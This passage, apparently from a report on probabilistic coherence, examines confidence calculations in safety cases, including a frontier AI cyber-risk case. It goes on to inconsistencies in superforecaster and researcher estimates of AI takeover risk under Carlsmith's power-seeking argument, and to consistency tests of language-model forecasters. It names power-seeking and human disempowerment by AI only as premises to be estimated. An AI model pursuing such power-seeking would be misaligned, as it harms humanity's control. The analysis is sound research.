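| Relationship between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
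| Each builds on the ones before | Multiply conditional confidences: 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| They cover separate parts of the problem, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| One removes all the doubts that the others remove | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each removes doubts independently across the whole problem | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45%, depending on the relationship, so misreading a link in a safety case can change it by a factor of 150. An ordinary coherence check would not detect the error, because nobody estimates the main claim's probability separately.

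One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples contains a redundant credence. They suppose that assessors are 95% confident that testing ensures there is no unreachable code, and 90% confident that a separate analysis of the code ensures the same. If the two are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, which gives just under 90%. But the assessors were already 95% confident from testing alone, and a second source of support should not make them less confident. The result is acceptable as a cautious minimum, but as a credence it contradicts the 95%.

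For more complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network. In their example, a faulty program can pass its tests because the standard used to judge the results may be wrong. In the network, the chance of a faulty program passing is 33%, but it falls to 13% if the engineers first require good evidence that the specification is testable. Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the probabilities, and value the exercise mainly for showing how the parts depend on one another. They also argue that software cannot derive such a network from the safety argument alone, because the argument does not record how its subclaims depend on each other. Systems like AMTAIR face the same difficulty whenever the text leaves those dependencies unstated.

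### A frontier AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Their example is an "inability" argument, which is meant to show that the system cannot cause the harm. Its two main parts are that the system would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

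Barrett and colleagues tested the product and sum-of-doubts methods on a fragment with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. The sum-of-doubts method divides the 5% total doubt among the seven components, which allows about 0.7% each. The product method gives nearly the same answer, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought it would be very hard to reach such confidence in claims about the future, and expected a full safety case to be harder still. They noted that arguments with several independent lines of support might do better.

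Even 95% may not be enough for a catastrophic risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the overall risk as

R = P(argument correct) × R(if correct) + P(argument wrong) × R(if wrong).

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million and assessors are 95% confident in its argument. If the risk is 1% when the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about one in 2,000, and almost all of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong.

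Barrett and colleagues also examined a claim that developers would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. The claim depends on detecting new attacks within a day, revising the safety case within five days of detection and taking the system offline within a day of finding that the safety claim no longer holds. They estimated the probabilities of these steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. The sum of doubts gives a minimum probability of zero for the claim, while the product gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, as in Carlsmith's argument, so the product is exact. If the estimates were unconditional, the probability of all three steps succeeding could be anything from 0% to 48%.

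Barrett and colleagues proposed replacing the experts in a Delphi panel with language models to produce the estimates at the bottom of an argument. In the usual Delphi method, experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues argue that using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce and could make the reasoning more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and agreement between models is weak evidence if they share the same mistaken assumptions. Testing the panel for coherence would also require asking it separately about the top-level claim.

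Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying could improve a safety case by drawing attention to its weak points. As with the doom-debate map, the benefit they describe comes from examining the argument and doesn't depend on finding incoherent credences.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 techniques for measuring confidence in safety arguments and found examples where each gave implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply to these examples and argue that their own new method avoids such results.

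In one type of example, 19 of an argument's 20 subclaims have high confidence and one has very low confidence. If the 19 have 95% and the other has 5%, the average is 90.5%, so the weak subclaim barely affects the result. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that assessors using their method would have rejected the argument before calculating anything, because they could not have accepted the weak subclaim as true.

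This reply works for a subclaim at 5% but is less convincing for one at 60%, because some assessors might accept a subclaim at that level. The average would then be 93.25%. If the main claim means that the system can handle all 20 hazards, that figure is incoherent, because the main claim can be no more probable than its weakest subclaim, at 60%. Averaging is correct only if the subclaims describe equally likely situations, exactly one of which will arise, and the main claim is that the system will handle whichever one it is.

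Graydon and Holloway also showed that the average can depend on how the argument is divided. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because such arguments usually divide naturally and the confidence in each smaller piece would be lower. A simpler answer is to keep the weights consistent. If the original subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten parts should have a twentieth, and the average remains 72.5%.

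Another example applies a method by Zhao and colleagues to an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When confidence that the list is complete rises from 85% to 99.9%, confidence in the system's safety rises only from 89.5% to 90.0%. When confidence in the list falls to 0.01%, confidence in safety is still 86.4%. Graydon and Holloway found it implausible that such large changes should matter so little. Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies confidence in the list by the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, so confidence in safety is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

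The figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that the system has an 86.4% chance of being safe even if its list of hazards is incomplete, while Bloomfield and Rushby treat that chance as zero. Both assumptions are coherent. Zero is suitable for a cautious minimum, but a system can be safe even if its engineers missed a hazard, so a realistic figure requires evidence about how dangerous the missed hazards are likely to be.

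## Contradictions in published AI risk estimates

Few published estimates of AI risk include enough redundant credences for anyone to check for contradictions. A review of Carlsmith's argument by superforecasters is an exception. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith then worked, funded it through a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment. In September 2022, each of 21 superforecasters independently gave credences in the six premises and an overall probability. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the reviewers could challenge each other and other superforecasters could join in. The final figures, from May 2023, are the medians of everyone's last answers.

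| | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-Seeking | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median overall probability | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith describes the overall figure as the probability that all six premises are true. A single person who gave the May 2023 median answers would be incoherent, because the six credences multiply to 0.2%, and even the first five multiply to 0.5%, half the stated overall probability of 1%. In September 2022, the product was instead three times the overall median. A single bias, such as underestimating the probability of long chains of premises, would not explain both gaps. Medians can produce gaps in either direction even if every forecaster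 is coherent.

### Medians do not multiply

Suppose three forecasters each give a credence for an argument's first premise, and another for its second premise given the first. The first forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.1, the second gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the third gives 0.5 for both. The median is 0.5 for each premise, and the product of the medians is 0.25. But the forecasters' own products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, so the median product is 0.09. A forecaster who has the median credence for one premise may not have the median for the other premise or for the conclusion.

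The gap can also be in the opposite direction. The three imaginary forecasters below are each coherent, and their medians exactly match those Good Judgment published in May 2023.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 24% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Second forecaster | 80% | 90% | 58% | 60% | 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Third forecaster | 80% | 90% | 58% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.004% |
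| Median | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1.0% |

The published medians therefore don't show that any superforecaster was incoherent.

The superforecasters' September 2022 answers, listed in a public spreadsheet, give very different estimates depending on how they are combined. Twenty of the 21 reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying the median answers for the six premises gives 0.9%, as in the first table. If each reviewer's own six numbers are multiplied first, the median of the products is about 0.14% and the mean is 1.5%. The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, although all three come from almost exactly the same data.

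Unlike the median, the mean preserves coherence. A group could average its members' probabilities for premise 1, for premises 1 and 2 together, and so on down the chain, then divide each average by the one before to get a group credence for each premise. Those credences would always multiply to the group's overall probability. But a few people can dominate the mean. Two of the 20 reviewers, with products of 16% and 7.8%, account for four-fifths of the 1.5% mean.

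### The reviewers' individual answers

Only a person's own answers can show whether that person is coherent. In September 2022, 18 reviewers gave a number for each of the six premises and for the overall probability. For 13 of them, the overall probability matches the product of the six numbers, apart from what look like rounding differences. The table below lists the other five, with the logarithmic profit that a bettor could make from the gap between the two figures. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure.

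| Reviewer | Product of the premises | Stated overall | Logarithmic profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 0.047 |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 0.113 |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.0006 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 0.003 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.003 |

The first two fail badly. In both cases, the overall figure equals the reviewer's credence in premise 5, that the problem grows until humanity has permanently lost power. This may be a coincidence, since 5% and 15% are common answers. Or the reviewers may have estimated premise 5 on its own, when the question was how likely it was if the first four premises came true. Another reviewer, whose overall answer appears as "20% or around 0%", gave 20% to premise 6. That reviewer's six credences multiply to about 0.0002%.

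The figures for AI expert 10 are averages of two sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Averaging can create a gap, but not one this large. Even if the expert had given all the higher credences in one set, the averages for the premises would allow an overall figure of at most about 0.03%.

Four of the five overall figures are higher than the product. Those reviewers might have been thinking of any catastrophe caused by AI, including routes that skip a premise, which would make their answers coherent. This explanation doesn't work for Non-expert 6, whose overall figure is lower than the product. But that violation is one of the mildest in the table, and changing the probability of one premise by a few points would remove it.

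The 13 matching answers are weaker evidence of good judgment than they seem, because at least two reviewers almost certainly calculated their overall probability by multiplying the probabilities of their premises. Their answers were 0.000009% and 0.000002%, and people don't arrive at numbers like these by intuition. We can't tell what these reviewers would have estimated without calculating.

### Different dates and definitions

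Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI) separately from the six premises. In May 2023, their median probabilities were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice their overall figure for Carlsmith's argument.

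These figures don't conflict. The 2.4% covers an extra 130 years and includes catastrophes that don't depend on one of Carlsmith's premises, so it should be higher than 1%. It leaves out catastrophes from AGI built after 2070, which a full estimate for the period to 2200 would include.

The superforecasters gave an 80% probability to APS systems being feasible by 2070 and 40% to AGI existing by then. Carlsmith noted that the definitions make these estimates compatible, but questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap. APS systems need to excel only at some tasks, and premise 1 doesn't require anyone to build them. If every AGI would also be an APS system, the first probability must be at least as high as the second, and these estimates meet that requirement.

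Other superforecasters, in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, gave answers that look more contradictory. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they put the chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 at 50%, but in a follow-up survey put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%. The follow-up survey used its own definition of AGI, so these answers conflict only if anything that counts as advanced AI would also meet that definition. In that case, the probability for 2070 should be at least as high as the one for 2060.

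The tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), also defined disaster in two ways. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, while extinction was a separate question. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9%, and of extinction at 1%. The median expert put them at 20% and 6%. In both groups extinction has the lower probability, as it should, because it is the narrower outcome.

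Neither definition matches Carlsmith's, under which humanity's permanent loss of power can be a catastrophe even if everyone survives. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 40% to the last step of his argument, that such a loss would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this step as largely a philosophical question. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, even if their forecasts about what AI will do stayed the same.

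### Survey questions that should agree

If a survey randomly assigns AI researchers to different versions of a question, the groups should have similar beliefs. Conflicts between their answers can therefore reveal a problem even if nobody has answered more than one version.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

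If an occupation is a complicated task, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation should then be at least as probable as high-level machine intelligence by any date, so its probability by 2047 should be at least 50%. Taking medians can't explain the conflict between the two forecasts, because Grace and colleagues averaged the researchers' probability distributions. If every researcher's answers were coherent and used the terms this way, the averages would be coherent too, apart from error from sampling and from fitting curves to a few answers per person.

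The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The average forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years, much longer than for high-level machine intelligence. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the surveys, puts the gap at 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

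Grace and colleagues don't know why the two answers differ. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers asked about full automation first had to consider four particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. They may have thought of physical work, or of when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. The former employee suspects that many understood a "task" as something narrower and better specified than a job, in which case the two answers are compatible. The researchers expected machine intelligence in 24 years but AI solutions to famous mathematical problems in 27, which suggests that they did not take "every task" literally. But the former employee points out that few people answered both questions, and that humans might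 not be able to solve those problems either.

A second comparison avoids the problem of definitions. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers for the years when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The event was the same, so the format must have changed the answers.

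They also asked about extinction in three ways, with each researcher seeing only one version.

| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

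The second cause is a special case of the first, since AI advances could also lead to extinction through deliberate misuse. It should therefore have the lower probability, but both its median and its mean are higher. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2022 survey found the same pattern, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. A specific description can seem more probable than a general one that includes it, perhaps because the specific one is easier to imagine. The third version adds only a time limit, and its mean is lower than the first version's, as it should be.

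Some individual researchers must also have given conflicting answers. Most respondents answered another question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming that it is built. Only 37.8% gave a probability of at least 10% to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. But of those asked about losing control of AI, 51.4% gave at least 10% to extinction or severe disempowerment. If this group answered the question about long-run effects like everyone else, at least 13.6% of its members gave 10% or more to the narrower disaster and less than 10% to the broader one. Their answers are consistent only if they expected disaster from AI that falls short of high-level machine intelligence, or didn't regard permanent disempowerment as extremely bad. Grace and colleagues describe the answers to these questions as mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but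 overlooks these cases.

The XPT researchers found a much larger effect in a survey of college graduates. Grace and colleagues report that the graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

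A coherence check would probably miss an effect like this if everyone answered every question in the same format. A person's credences might be coherent when given as percentages and also when given as odds, even if the odds implied a risk a million times smaller. Mixing formats could reveal the problem. For example, someone might give Carlsmith's premises percentages that multiply to 5%, then see the odds of being struck by lightning and give the conclusion odds of one in 100,000. The contradiction would show that the format mattered, but not which answer to trust.

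### A forecast of votes

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public every month about the future of AI. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and predict what share of the panel will then choose each as the closest match to what happened. In preliminary results, the average expert expected 29.8% to choose slow, 47.9% moderate and 22.3% rapid.

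The institute first reported the figure for rapid progress, by then 23%, as if it were the probability of that scenario. It corrected the wording after a critic writing as titotal objected, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes. The figure is the share of panellists expected to choose rapid progress. An expert who is sure that 23% of them will choose it, and so sees no chance that most will, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise expects nobody to. An expected share of 23% is compatible with any probability from 0% to 46% that at least half the panel will choose rapid progress. The upper limit is 46% because a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will choose it, and nobody otherwise, gives an average of 23%.

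A coherence check would not have caught this error, because the three preliminary figures add up to 100%, as both vote shares and probabilities must. A mapmaker who entered 23% as a credence in rapid progress would see no warning unless the panellists had also given a direct probability for it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The most common objection to Carlsmith's method is that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives a result that is too low. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with an example from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a probability of 50%, for a total of about 2%. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's numbers, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two,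 but prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky blames three errors, which Carlsmith later listed as possible weaknesses of his own method: not fully assuming that the earlier stages have happened, overlooking other routes to the outcome, and avoiding probabilities near 0 or 1. The first is hard to avoid even for people who know to use conditional probabilities. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than expected, but people change their minds less when they imagine those wins than when they see them.

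Slight overcaution about each premise compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. If the right credence for each of six premises is 80%, the product is 26%. Someone who finds 80% too bold and gives each premise 65% gets 7.5%.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter answered that Kaufman could still have made the first error. Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, cryonics would probably have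 become a large and successful field, which would make revival more likely.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the objection to Carlsmith. Soares argued that a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, which produces a total of about 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares gave the three-step version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly filled in the six-premise version, he got 69%. These totals are coherent because the three-step total is higher, but Soares took the difference as a sign that he was not immune to the bias, and thought his actual probability of catastrophe was higher than both.

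Soares was also unimpressed that Carlsmith had reworded the argument as a case for survival, in which humanity is safe if any one of the dangerous premises fails. That version lists many ways to survive, so moderate credences raise the probability of survival, just as they lower the probability of catastrophe in the original. Soares suggested writing a second argument in which survival requires several things to go right. With illustrative credences of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Someone who accepted both that argument and Carlsmith's would assign 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival. If each argument covered every way of reaching its outcome, the two probabilities would have to add up to 100%, so the missing 72.5% would mean that at least one argument contained a mistake.

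Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, thought its framing as a disaster to be avoided would also lower people's estimates. It leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that does. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a disastrous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. Lifland's credences were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave a 35% to 40% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route, which is coherent with the 30%.

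Carlsmith had cited both Yudkowsky and Kaufman in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. In his reply to Soares, he argued that some claims do depend on several separate things, and that multiplying small numbers is the right way to estimate, for example, the chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He said an argument should be divided where its parts are separate, and that a hidden factor that would make several premises true together should become a premise itself. He thought that even the simplest argument for catastrophe needs at least three steps: AI arrives, alignment is hard, and people fail to cope. He did not think that most of the risk came from routes that skip his premises. He replied to Lifland that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in many questions outside the report, such as the misuse of AI systems that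 do what their users want.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many routes to an outcome can make it look too likely. Someone who gives 5% to each of ten independent routes gets a total of about 40%. If the right figure for each route was 1%, the total should have been less than 10%.

The consistency checks can't detect either bias from the premise estimates alone. Someone who gives 50% to all six of Carlsmith's premises passes every test. The bias becomes visible only if the same person also estimates the overall probability directly, for instance at 20%, preferably before seeing the premises. Good Judgment asked reviewers whether the product of their estimates differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. But this question came after all the premises, when many reviewers had probably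 already multiplied their estimates.

Even a direct estimate made first would not settle the dispute. Soares would regard the 20% as closer to the truth and the probabilities assigned to the premises as too low. A sceptic could answer that the 20% is too high, because people overestimate the probability of dramatic events until they have to consider each step.

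## How language models are tested and how they score

Good Judgment's reviewers could multiply the probabilities they gave the premises before giving an overall probability, so many of their answers were automatically consistent. Testers can prevent this with a language model by asking each question in a separate conversation. When the question supplies all the evidence, the best models of 2026 rarely break the simplest rules of probability. Many still make mistakes when an answer has to combine several judgments, as the conclusion of an argument map does.

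### From chess positions to ten checks

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr introduced this kind of test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to find errors in systems whose answers people cannot verify. For example, the chess engine Leela sometimes gave different chances of winning for a position and its mirror image, so at least one estimate was wrong.

They also tested GPT-4 as a forecaster. One set of questions concerned the Democrats winning the 2024 American presidential election (A) and winning the popular vote (B). GPT-4 gave a probability for each event, and for each event given the other. The four answers should satisfy

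P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A),

because both sides equal the probability of A and B together. On sets like this, GPT-4 broke the equation badly more than half the time. It did better than the older GPT-3.5 on simpler tests, such as giving opposite probabilities to opposite events, but not clearly better on this one.

Paleka and colleagues turned the idea into an automated pipeline with five steps:

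1. Collect base questions. They took 242 from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold and used another 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. Each question comes with rules for what counts as a "yes".
2. Build sets of related questions. GPT-4o writes negations, paraphrases and combinations of the base questions. A model first rates how relevant the questions in each possible combination are to one another, and the software keeps the best 200 of 2,000 for each check. This avoids asking, for example, about the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production.
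3. Verify the logic. Another call to a language model rejects sets that don't have the intended relationship.
4. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
5. Score each set of answers with the logarithmic profit and the frequentist measure.

The questions in one set are whether the United States will pass a federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 2028, whether Canada will adopt a nationwide AI policy by then, and whether both will happen. The table lists the ten checks and the share of sets that o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, failed on each at a logarithmic profit of 0.01.

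| Check | Questions | Rule | Failed, website questions | Failed, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | The two add up to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | A; A reworded | The two are equal | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | A; B, which A guarantees | B is at least as probable as A | 27% | 18% |
| And | A; B; A and B | Fréchet bounds for "and" | 24% | 23% |
| Or | A; B; A or B | Fréchet bounds for "or" | 48% | 48% |
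| AndOr | A; B; A and B; A or B | The first two and the last two have the same sum | 65% | 57% |
| But | A; B without A; A or B | The first two add up to the third | 60% | 63% |
| Cond | A; B given A; A and B | The first two multiply to the third | 41% | 66% |
| CondCond | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The first three multiply to the fourth | 30% | 54% |
| ExpEvidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | A is the weighted average of its two conditional probabilities | 47% | 45% |

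Failure rates for different checks are not directly comparable, because a rule that only sets a range is easier to satisfy. But o1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check. A paraphrase involves no logic beyond recognising the same question, so many of the negation failures probably came from unstable answers rather than from misunderstanding "not".

Of the ten checks, CondCond is the closest to an argument map. It has the same form as Carlsmith's first three premises, together with a direct estimate of the probability that all three are true. The 30% failure rate on website questions may understate the model's inconsistency, because the product of three probabilities is often small and the threshold is lenient for small numbers.

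### Stock returns and a hundredfold spread

When one model writes related questions and another checks them, mistakes may remain. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this problem by asking only about stock returns, where the logical links follow from the definitions of the ranges. They chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date between August and December 2025. For each, the model was given the previous 60 daily returns, scaled to a common size, but not the company's name. It then gave a probability for each of the 14 events described earlier, using a separate session for each event.

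The 15 models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. The mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make a typical set of answers from the Mistral model coherent, at least one of the 14 probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B was also more coherent than several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so coherence does not always improve with each generation. Andrews and Sarkar left every model on its provider's default setting, so differences in how much each model reasons may partly explain the results. GPT-OSS-120B was still not fully coherent. Its arbitrage profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six, far more than rounding to four decimal places could cause.

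Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for their further experiments. In one, they showed it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about all 16 combinations of ranges, such as stock A falling sharply while stock B rises slightly. Adding the combinations raised the arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the original test.

Some of that rise could come from asking more questions, so they ran another comparison with eight questions in every set. Four asked about one stock alone and four about combined events involving both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four combined events covered every way stock A could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the "dispersed" sets, the combined events belonged to different ranges, so their probabilities had no such required total. The profit was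 0.001 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets, and 0.002 higher when the combined events concerned two days instead of two stocks.

Each answer came from a separate session, and the linked sets include one more equation that the answers can break, so this result does not mean that the model answered the linked questions less carefully. Similarly, an argument map that records few links will make an estimator look more coherent than a detailed map would, even if the estimator's judgment is the same.

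Andrews and Sarkar also asked the model about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The arbitrage profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080 at all three distances, nearly four times the profit for next-day returns. The events had the same logical structure as before, but the prompt was longer and included an instruction to assume that the stock would still be listed, which may account for some of the increase.

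### Headlines, hunches and phone batteries

A coherent forecaster may change every probability after reading the news, but the new probabilities should still be consistent with one another. GPT-OSS-120B often gave probabilities that were not. Its incoherence rose slightly when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name to the prompt, and rose a lot when they also added a headline about the company from the same day.

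Forecasting advice had a similar effect. Andrews and Sarkar told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range, start from those proportions and then use its judgment. This greatly increased the incoherence, although just giving it the counts reduced it. This is probably because the model adjusted the starting proportions separately in each session, with nothing to keep the adjustments consistent.

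They also tried seven short remarks that should not have affected coherence, and at least six of them made it significantly worse. Some remarks mentioned having had coffee that morning, being scared about what the stock might do, or having a phone battery at 70%. The worst were an expression of optimism and a remark from someone who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details raised incoherence up to tenfold.

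The gut feeling is one example of how this can happen, because the same remark accompanied every question, including questions about opposite events. Suppose a model would otherwise give 40% to an event and 60% to its opposite, but moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%. The same could happen if a user mentions a personal estimate of AI risk while asking a model about each premise of an argument. However, Andrews and Sarkar tested this on only one model and with stock returns.

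Even the method of reading a probability from the model can change the result. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items with three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. In many items, the task is to label a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. They asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether each label was correct and whether it was not correct. They obtained its answers both by asking it to write a probability and by reading the probabilities it assigned internally to "yes" and "no" as the next word of its answer.

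The probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The written probabilities missed this total by 0.122 on average, and the internal ones by 0.293. The written totals averaged 1.05, and the internal totals averaged 0.74. In 196 of 480 pairs, the internal probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Li and colleagues ran the model with its reasoning switched off, so the model might do better with reasoning on. But the difference between the written and internal results shows that a measured contradiction can come from how the answer is read as well as from the model's judgment.

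### Asking every question at once

Putting all the questions in one prompt improved coherence the most in these experiments. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities together, its incoherence fell almost to zero, with the remainder about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped. But when neither of two events guaranteed the other, asking about them together made the answers less coherent than asking separately.

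A model that sees the full list can judge a few ranges and calculate the rest by addition. The result therefore shows that GPT-OSS-120B can give consistent probabilities when it sees how they are related, but not that it would give the same probability if asked about one event alone, which is how most people use a forecaster.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) ask a model related forecasting questions in separate chats, then ask the same questions in a single chat. The separate chats test whether all the answers could come from one probability distribution. They describe the single chat as testing a weaker property, that the model stays coherent within one conversation.

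Putting related questions in a single request does not help every system. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent it ten related questions about each item, first in separate requests and then all in one. The probabilities it gave for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by 0.064 in both cases. The reason is unclear because Jev's design is not public, but a model that does not write out its reasoning may be unable to compare its answers.

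Averaging repeated answers, another simple remedy, did little to reduce GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions. The model gave the same answer in all five rounds to 95% of the questions, so there was almost no noise to remove. Its contradictions were mostly stable differences between its answers to different questions.

Whether to show a model the whole argument map depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a coherent set of numbers can show it the whole map, but testing whether the model's judgments agree requires asking for each one with the rest of the map hidden.

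### Causes that a model has to infer

The stock test uses simple events, and exactly how they overlap is clear. Potash's test is closer to the reasoning in an argument, where a model has to estimate how likely an explanation is and how much it would matter if true. His interest came from Scientist AI, a system proposed by the research organisation LawZero that would answer questions by averaging over possible explanations of the evidence.

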